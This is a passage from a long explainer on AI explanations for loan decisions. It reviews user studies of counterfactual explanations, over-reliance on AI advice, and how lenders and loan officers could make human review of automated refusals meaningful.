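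An engineer can then test whether the activation matters to the decision by changing "poor" to "wealthy" in the description, rebuilding an activation from each version and adding the difference to the model's activation. For comparison, the engineer tries a random change of the same size. If only the edited description turns the refusal into an approval, the activation probably affects the decision. If the decision doesn't change, that is weak evidence against the description, because the edit from rabbit to mouse worked only about half the time.

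The lender also needs confirmation that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a check when Claude answered an English message about vodka in Russian. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so that word alone could not explain the switch. The lender can likewise test the autoencoder's description by changing only the address and running the model again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the address affected the decision, and a US lender may have to name it as a principal reason. If the model refuses the applicant at every address the lender tries, the description alone does not justify telling the applicant that the neighbourhood counted against them.

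## The work left to the person decided about

Suppose the lender has checked that its explanation is true and sends it to the applicant. The notice lists missed payments, income and debt as the reasons for the refusal, and states that an income of 42 thousand or a debt of 6 thousand would have led to approval. The table lists the tasks this leaves to the applicant. Its entries come from reasoning about this example, not from measurements.

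| Task | What the applicant needs | What the lender could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | A few minutes, and an idea of what the lender counts as "debt" and "income" | Defining the terms and showing the figures it used |
| Check the data | Payslips, bank statements, perhaps a credit report; some hours | Giving the source and date of each figure |
| Contest or comply | Knowing which corrections would change the decision | Rerunning the model with the corrected figure |
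| Choose an option | Knowledge of their own job, family and plans | Producing options within limits that the applicant sets |
| Turn the option into steps | Knowing which debts to pay first, how fast, and what may get in the way | Drawing up a repayment schedule |
| Carry out the steps | Months of effort and, for the debt option, 6 thousand in cash | Very little |
| Apply again | Another form, and knowing when the new figures will reach the lender | Keeping the file open and reassessing it on an agreed date |

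### Reading the notice

Most researchers who proposed methods for producing counterfactuals never tested them on people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a 2021 review, led by Keane, of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21 per cent included any test with users, and about 7 per cent tested specific properties of the method they proposed. Others give the first figure as one in three, but the 21 per cent is more likely to be right because it comes from Keane's own paper. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still relied on the review's figures and described tests with real users as surprisingly scarce.

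In one of the more careful tests, Warren and colleagues showed 127 people a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, weight, sex, drinking time and whether the stomach is full. For 40 cases, participants predicted the app's answer and then saw the correct one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A third read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then predicted 40 more cases without help. The table gives their accuracy over both rounds and their summed ratings on two questionnaires.

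| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half the people in the cases were over the limit, so anyone who gave the same answer every time would have scored 50 per cent. Counterfactuals added about two correct answers in every 40 compared with no explanation. Their lead in accuracy over causal explanations was too small to rule out chance, yet people were much more satisfied with them and trusted them more. Feeling informed was therefore not the same as being able to predict the system. But counterfactuals did not clearly beat no explanation on satisfaction or trust, so the difference in ratings may be due to how little people liked the causal explanations, which just repeated a fact they already had.

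Participants also did better on sex and stomach-fullness, which have two values each, than on weight, units or time. They improved between the two rounds only on those two inputs. If the same holds for loans, "no missed payment" will be easier to grasp than "an income of 42".

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* (2023), Celar and Byrne report four experiments with 731 people, using the same kind of task and a less familiar one about chemical safety. Participants again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but did not predict the AI's decisions any better with them. When participants had to make the decisions themselves, counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. A refused applicant mostly needs to predict the AI's decisions, specifically how the lender's model will treat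 their next application.

Readers may also learn something false from an explanation. In research with 364 people, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions changed lay people's beliefs about what causes what in the real world. Most such systems learn only which things occur together, so the change was unjustified. A patient who reads that a lower insulin level would have given a lower diabetes risk score may conclude that lowering insulin prevents diabetes. A borrower could similarly mistake a statistical pattern in a lender's system for advice on managing money.

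In some settings, people prefer other kinds of explanation to counterfactuals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people watch 14 short driving scenarios and explain in their own words what one car did. Some prompts asked what had influenced the car, some asked why it took those actions to reach its goal, and some asked what change to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the explanations. They rated explanations by purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, and the more an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose, the more highly they tended to rate its quality and trustworthiness.

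These were ratings, and a good rating doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone do anything. The finding is also hard to apply to lending. Knowing that a car braked to let a pedestrian cross tells a passenger a lot. The purpose of refusing a loan is to avoid lending to someone who may not repay, which is the same for every refused applicant and gives none of them anything to act on.

### Checking the figures and deciding whether to contest them

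Only the applicant can say whether the lender's figures match their circumstances, and they need to see the figures to do so. If the stated reason is only "missed payments", the applicant can't tell how many the lender counted or which ones. If it is "debt", they can't tell whether the lender included a student loan or a credit card they clear every month. The lender already has these details and could print them beside the reasons at almost no cost.

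Correcting an error in the applicant's record does not always change the decision. If the missed payment is a mistake, removing it raises the score to 0.2 and the lender approves. If the mistake is instead an income recorded as 30 that was really 35, the corrected score is −0.1 + 1.75 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −0.35, and the lender refuses again. The correction still helps, because the applicant would now need to reduce the debt only to 8.5, by repaying 3.5 thousand instead of 6. Nobody could work this out from a ranked list of reasons. The lender can do it with one run of the model, and could offer to before the applicant spends weeks trying to get payslips from an old employer.

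Rerunning the model won't help an applicant whose record is accurate but misleading, such as someone who missed a payment while in hospital. That applicant has to persuade a human reviewer, if the law or the lender's policy provides for one, and needs hospital letters and some skill at arguing a case. Applicants with little time or confidence may well give up on a good case.

### Choosing among the options

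General rules about which inputs can change leave many options open, and several researchers have built tools that let applicants narrow them. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) describes one for models that add up a separate curve for each input, plus some effects of pairs of inputs. The tool shows five plans at a time. Users can rate how hard each input is to change, from very easy to impossible, set the range they would accept, and limit how many inputs a plan may alter, then ask for new plans. They can also enter hypothetical values and see how the predicted decision changes.

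Wang and colleagues recruited 50 crowdworkers in the United States to try the tool, using a model trained on data from a real lending website. They kept the 41 who answered at least half the questions correctly in a short quiz on the tool. Each participant picked a refused application they felt comfortable pretending was theirs, and searched until they found a plan they would accept.

Of the 41, 33 chose plans that reflected limits they had set, and eight chose from the plans the tool offered at the start. They typically went through three rounds, or about 15 plans, and took 8 minutes 38 seconds on average. The chosen plans changed about two of the 20 inputs, most often the size of the loan. Six of these plans came from people who had marked the loan amount as very easy to change, and nine from people who had marked it as impossible. A lender could not have guessed this from its records.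 (The loan formula has no input for the amount, so the applicant in the example can't use the most popular option.)

The 33 to 8 split is weaker evidence than it looks because the study had no comparison group, and people who search until they are satisfied usually stop at a later plan, which in this tool was also a more personal one. Participants' reasons for rejecting plans are more informative. One wrote, "My income is fixed." Another thought it must be a bug that asking for an extra 13 dollars would lead to approval. A third rejected a plan about "credit utilization", the share of a credit limit in use, because they still didn't understand the term after reading the tool's definition. Participants typically opened such definitions 25 times in a session, so a printed letter would need to explain its terms well.

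They were also curious about what the plans left out. Although the task didn't require it, 32 of the 41 tried invented values, and about 60 per cent of the inputs they tried were not in the plan on the screen.

Wang and colleagues leave people free to explore, while Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) propose a tool that collects people's preferences and steers them towards plans that will work. A guided tool would suit applicants who don't know where to begin, but it also gives the lender more influence over which loan or plan they end up with.

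### From "debt 6" to steps

Once the applicant has settled on a debt of 6, they still have to work out how to reach it. Repaying 6 thousand in a year means finding 500 a month, plus interest. The applicant earns 2,500 a month before tax, so the repayments alone would take a fifth of their income. Raising their income to 42 would mean a 40 per cent rise. A lender's program can do these sums, but it lacks facts such as a rent increase in March or an uncle who might lend the applicant the money. Some people who could put aside 500 a month would do better to save up and not borrow at all, but a program that searches only for routes to approval won't suggest this.

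In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested how well people plan when an explanation leaves out something that matters to them. By then, researchers had proposed more than 350 algorithms for producing counterfactuals, many of them meant to advise people who had been refused, and had mostly assumed that a counterfactual was the right form for that advice.

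The participants played career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. A course added one star, and participants could pick up to four courses over three semesters. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so the plan had to get them accepted as soon as possible. Participants earned a larger bonus for faster success. The inputs to the model that decided on the applications did not include the timetable or the risk of eviction.

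In the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual, which gave star ratings that would have been enough, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. Upadhyay and colleagues call the list "reason codes", and it resembles the principal reasons in an American refusal letter. In half the tasks, the timetable clashed with the advice, so taking the courses in the counterfactual would need all three semesters, although another combination would have worked in two. Two further experiments compared the list with other explanations. In each pair of figures below, the second is for the ranked list.

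| Compared with the ranked list | People analysed | Students accepted | Semesters needed when the timetable clashed | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% v 77.2% | 2.90 v 2.47 | 74% |
| Bars showing each skill's weight | 100 | 81.0% v 79.2% | 2.62 v 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% v 72.3% | 2.95 v 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual got no more students accepted than the list did, and when its advice clashed with the timetable, students took nearly half a semester longer. Most participants followed the counterfactual anyway, but with the list, most noticed that the top skill came too late in the timetable and put more courses into the next skill on the list. Three-quarters still preferred the counterfactual, usually because it was specific. A lender that chose its notices by asking customers which they preferred would pick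 the kind of explanation that served these students worse.

Following the counterfactual exactly would always have worked, but more than a fifth of the plans made with a counterfactual failed. Some participants swapped courses to save time and guessed wrong about what the model would accept.

The researchers created the clash, which ensured that anyone who followed the counterfactual would be slow. The experiment therefore shows that such cases can occur but doesn't measure how often they do, though Upadhyay and colleagues think clashes are more realistic than perfect fits, since no lender knows everything that matters to an applicant. When the timetable suited the advice, participants were slightly faster with the counterfactual than with the list, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08. In the third experiment, some timetables suited only one of the two counterfactuals. Participants mostly found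 the one that fitted, and needed 2.13 semesters, against 2.34 with the list.

The ranked list was also easier to act on here than it would be in a refusal letter, because a student can take a course in any skill listed. A list for the loan formula would probably start with the missed payment, which the applicant can't undo. The results suggest sending the reasons together with several counterfactuals, so that an applicant whose circumstances rule out one route can plan another. The three experiments did not test that combination.

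### Carrying out the steps and applying again

People often carry out only part of a plan, and *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) considers applicants who follow the advice partway and then return for more. Suppose the applicant repays 3 thousand, runs out of spare money and reapplies with a debt of 9. The score is −0.3, so the lender refuses and runs its search again. If the new notice gives only the nearest change on the original scales, it will recommend an income of 36 (a distance of 0.6) rather than a debt of 6 (0.75), even though the applicant chose the debt option because they couldn't earn more. The lender could prevent this by recording which option the applicant chose.

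People can also learn how a system works through repeated attempts. To study this, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, built a game in which players feed a pack of imaginary animals called shubs. Players choose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model determines how fast the pack grows on that mixture. Nobody has prior beliefs about what shubs eat, so whatever players know by the end, they learned in the game. After every two feedings, players see a summary of their choices. Half of them also see counterfactuals, the mixtures that would have given a better result.

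Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for each of two experiments and excluded eight of the 90 for poor-quality data. In the first, growth depended on three of the plants, and players without counterfactuals learned very little, so the researchers ran a simpler version with two relevant plants. Overall, players who received counterfactuals did better at the game and rated the feedback as more usable. Kuhl discussed later work in an AIhub interview, *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), and reported that players performed better and learned more about the underlying pattern when the counterfactuals pointed to a better result, as they do when explaining a loan refusal.

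This is the most encouraging evidence that lay people can learn from counterfactuals, but the players could try again within seconds and lost only shubs when they chose badly. A borrower may get only one attempt a year. To learn nearly as fast as the players, an applicant would need to see how changes would affect the decision before making them, as users of GAM Coach can.

Applicants who reach the target still have to decide when to reapply. A lender that takes its debt figure from a credit agency may see the old balance for some weeks after the last repayment, and refuse someone who has done everything it asked. The lender could avoid this by accepting a bank statement, or by reassessing the file itself on an agreed date. GAM Coach lets users save a digitally signed receipt for the plan they chose, which a lender could treat as a promise to approve them if they meet the plan's terms. Wang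 and colleagues warn that using the tool for real loans would need further research with financial and legal experts, and with the people affected.

None of the participants in these experiments had to repay a debt, ask for a raise or live with a refusal, so the results don't show whether a notice changes what real borrowers do or gets them approved later. A lender could study this with the notices it already has to send. It could randomly choose which refused applicants receive only the reasons and which also receive counterfactuals, then compare how many in each group reapply, get approved and repay. The comparison would have to include everyone who received a notice, because people who found the advice useless may never apply again.

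## The work left to professionals who use the explanations

Refused applicants read an explanation after the decision. Loan officers, doctors and judges often see one beforehand, while they can still reject the system's recommendation, and developers use explanations to decide whether a model is fit to use at all. Suppose the lender's model recommends refusing the applicant, but a loan officer has the final say. The officer's screen shows the score of −0.6 and the attribution table from the first section, with the missed payment ranked first. The officer then has to:

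- understand what the numbers in the table mean;
- compare them with what they know about lending and about this applicant;
- notice what the table leaves out;
- decide whether to follow the recommendation;
- record the reasons.

### Understanding the format

The −0.5 beside income in the table is only a comparison with the reference group. An officer could easily mistake it for a fixed penalty on everyone who earns 30 thousand, or for a measure of how likely the applicant is to default.

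Even people who build models professionally misread such charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Five used SHAP charts, and six used charts of a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. All 11 had a printed tutorial.

The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, so the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four participants questioned it, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of doubt. One of the others admitted not knowing why the spike was there but still concluded that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out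 of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the score axis on a chart explaining one prediction, and 1.9 per cent could do so for the charts describing the model more generally. About half showed no understanding of the axis. People did better with the readable model's charts than with SHAP's, though the two tools described different models.

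The researchers also rearranged the input names for about half the people surveyed, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to use it. About two-thirds of all participants thought the model was ready. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model.

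*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports more hopeful results. Most of the ten practitioners it studied used an explanation tool successfully, despite struggling with background ideas such as how common each outcome is to begin with. It recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. Since the tutorial in the census study did so little, a lender should also ask its officers what the −0.5 means before they rely on it.

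### Judges who set counterfactuals aside

Professionals can misunderstand counterfactual explanations. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting American judges to think aloud about invented defendants based on real cases. A scoring tool that the judges already used in court recommended release conditions, from A (the least restrictive) to F. Each judge chose conditions for a defendant, then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient.

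All eight judges at first mistook these changes for facts. When a counterfactual included an extra pending charge, for example, some wanted to know what the charge was. In a real court, a judge who made this mistake could jail someone because of a conviction that never happened.

Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training. Nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they responded in much the same way. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is partly responsible. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had been someone with a different record.

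The judges had a point, since a counterfactual contains no new information about the defendant. It describes the tool, so it helps only someone who is wondering how far to trust the tool. One judge did see this use for it, and would question the tool's arithmetic if a single small change moved the recommendation a long way.

A loan officer could use "with an income of 42, the model would have recommended approval" in a similar way. If the payslips suggest that the applicant's income is really 32, the officer can see that the correction is too small to change the recommendation. The lender would probably have to teach officers to read the explanation this way, and the study suggests that a short lesson may not be enough. But the study involved only eight judges working through invented cases on video calls, so it can't show how most professionals would respond.

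### Comparing the explanation with what one knows

Professionals can add most when they know something that isn't in the data. Weld and Bansal describe a model for pneumonia patients in which a history of asthma *lowered* the risk of death. A doctor would find this odd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Researchers who checked the data concluded that patients with asthma had usually received prompt, aggressive treatment for their lungs. The model was accurate on past cases but would have badly underestimated the risk for a patient with asthma who hadn't received that treatment.

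The explanation helped with only part of this work. It showed the strange effect of asthma, but someone still had to realise that the model lacked an input, such as whether a lung specialist had seen the patient recently. The model was also readable, with a chart of asthma's effect for all patients. A doctor who saw only one patient's list of contributions might have overlooked a small negative number for asthma.

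Lists of feature contributions may not suit professionals. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, drew on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They argue that someone who sees a recommended change of dose wants to know why it makes medical sense, and that "age +0.12" doesn't answer that. They propose having language models explain recommendations in terms the profession uses and, where appropriate, favouring explanations that are plausible in context over ones that correspond strictly to the algorithm.

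The need is real, but this is a design proposal and doesn't test whether people make better decisions with it. The design could also make mistakes harder to find. A language model could easily have written a plausible medical reason why patients with asthma had a lower risk, and a busy doctor might then have stopped investigating.

### Noticing what is missing, and making people think first

People can miss an omission even when they have all the information they need to spot it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. The workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, giving the carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each.

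In a quarter of cases, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Anyone who compared the photograph with the AI's list could have seen that an ingredient was missing.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. For others, the researchers used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. These participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

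| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Accepting wrong advice in this way is called *over-reliance*. Forcing people to reflect reduced it, but they still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly rose, so those who had to reflect presumably did slightly worse when the AI was right.

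Participants found the forced designs more complex and, on average, rated them lower for trust and preference, though the differences in those two ratings were small enough to be due to chance. In general, the more people liked or trusted a system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong.

Forced reflection helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of completely correct answers, which had to include the best replacement, rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. A lender that made its officers decide first would probably catch more bad recommendations, but some officers would benefit much more than others.

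### Accepting advice whether it is right or wrong

If an AI is more accurate than the person using it, anything that persuades the person to follow it will improve their results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that this could account for many earlier successes. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The result fell short of the *complementary performance* researchers hope for, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

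To give people a fair chance of this, Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time.

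Adding an explanation brought no further gain on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 88 per cent when the words supporting the AI's answer were highlighted. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People therefore did better when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and exam questions they did worse when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person worked no better.

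The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about those, people did about 5 per cent better with its explanation than with the confidence figure alone. Most people found these mistakes easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after seeing a few of them.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the uncertain recommendations less often, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve. When they doubted the AI, they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

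### Why checking has to be cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from it. If so, these results need not mean that people are simply too trusting or too lazy to use explanations well. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

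Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a similar maze to make a broader claim. Suppose an AI's answer is that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, a person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

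Even an AI that is right in only 10 per cent of cases is useful if people can instantly recognise those cases. People who are right 80 per cent of the time on their own will then be right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent of cases.

Most explanations don't let readers check an AI's answer without doing the task themselves. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source, however, settles where Einstein was born. Both explanations are highlighted text, so a lender can't tell from the format alone whether an explanation will help its loan officers.

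Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies. They judged that in 24 of them the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Only three of those 24 showed complementary performance, and in those three people also achieved it without the explanation. The other five tests, where the explanation did let people verify the answer, all showed complementary performance.

That division may be neater than the evidence supports, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. One of the five successes is a quiz experiment. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same experiment among those in which the AI would have done better alone. The claim is plausible and fits the maze studies, but five successes are limited evidence for it.

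Explanations written by language models may have the same problem. GPT-4's explanations raised the confidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers more than their accuracy, though the volunteers were predicting GPT-4's answers, not making their own decisions. A loan officer would get more from a language model that pointed to the line in a bank statement where a payment is missing.

A loan officer can check whether the applicant missed a payment, whether the debt is really 12 thousand and whether the formula gives −0.6, but nobody can check in advance whether the applicant will repay. Of two borrowers with identical applications, one may default and the other repay. Fok and Weld's list includes a test on lending and several on predicting reoffending, and feature attributions didn't produce complementary performance in any of them.

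Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If the path through the maze is valid, it makes no difference how the AI found it. This is reasonable for an officer who only wants to know whether an answer is right. But a developer looking for faults in the model needs a faithful explanation, as does a US lender writing a refusal letter.

### A hundred cases in two hours

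The time it takes to check a case determines how many errors a reviewer can correct. Suppose an AI decides 100 cases and gets 80 right, and a reviewer has two hours to look for the 20 errors. The reviewer picks cases at random, corrects every error they find and never overturns a correct decision.

If each check takes one minute, the reviewer can check all 100 cases in 100 minutes and catch all 20 errors. If each takes ten minutes, the reviewer has time for only 12 cases. On average, a fifth of those will be wrong, so the reviewer catches 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 errors and misses the other 17.6. Checking all 100 cases at this speed would take 16 hours and 40 minutes.

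An explanation that cut the time from ten minutes to one would therefore be very valuable. Cutting it to three minutes would still help, because the reviewer could check 40 cases and catch 8 errors. But a faster check helps only if the reviewer still finds the errors. If the explanation is merely convincing, the reviewer might glance at each case for a minute and notice only 8 per cent of the errors, the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected in the meal experiment when they saw an explanation immediately.

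| Kind of check | Minutes per case | Cases checked | Errors caught, on average | Correct decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check without help | 10 | 12 | 2.4 | 82.4 |
| Full check with a partly helpful explanation | 3 | 40 | 8 | 88 |
| Full check with a verifiable explanation | 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Glance at a convincing explanation | 1 | 100 | 1.6 | 81.6 |

The reviewer who glances at all 100 cases catches fewer errors than the one who checks 12 properly. The 8 per cent comes from a very different task and may not apply to loans, but the comparison shows why the number of cases reviewed is a poor measure of review quality.

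### What this means for a required human review

Some of the laws described earlier give people a right to have a human review an automated decision. A lender can satisfy such a rule on paper by assigning one officer two hours for 100 refusals, or 1.2 minutes each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer has to approve most of the model's decisions after only a glance.

The officer would make better use of the time by reviewing only the cases where applicants ask for a review. If 12 people ask, the officer can check all of their cases fully. These cases may well contain more errors than a random sample, because applicants know their own records. If half of the 12 decisions were wrong, the officer would catch 6 errors instead of 2.4. This leaves out people who don't know they can ask or don't notice that anything is wrong, so the lender should still check some of the other refusals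 at random.

The lender can also make checking easier by putting the payslip beside the income figure and the bank statement beside the missed payment. It can test the review by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many the officers catch. If they catch very few, the lender needs to give them more time or better evidence.

More human judgement won't always make decisions more accurate. If nobody can verify whether an applicant will repay, officers working alone might be right in 70 per cent of cases and the model in 80. Officers who replaced the model's decisions with their own would then add ten errors per 100 cases. Their time is better spent correcting wrong figures and considering circumstances the model has no input for, such as an applicant's stay in hospital.

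### Recording why

A written reason doesn't prove that anyone checked the decision. In the census survey, one participant saw a chart with rearranged names and still wrote a plausible account of why a married, college-educated person would have a high income. A loan officer could similarly copy the top line of the attribution table into the file without checking the decision.

A more useful record would state what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation, which documents they checked, and why they followed or rejected it. It should also note any instruction to follow the model. One of the judges in the counterfactual study said that trainers had asked judges to follow the tool's recommendations during a pilot programme, although its developer says judges are free to depart from them. If nobody records such instructions, agreement with the tool can look like independent judgement.

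These records also let the lender assess officers more fairly. Fok and Weld object to the common practice of calling reliance on an AI appropriate only if its advice turns out to be right, because even a sensible decision can end badly. They would ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would alone. If a loan defaults, the lender would look at what the officer knew when approving it, which is possible only if the officer wrote it down.

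Developers can use the records too. If several officers overrule refusals because the applicant missed a payment while in hospital, the model probably needs an input for that, just as the pneumonia model needed one for earlier treatment.
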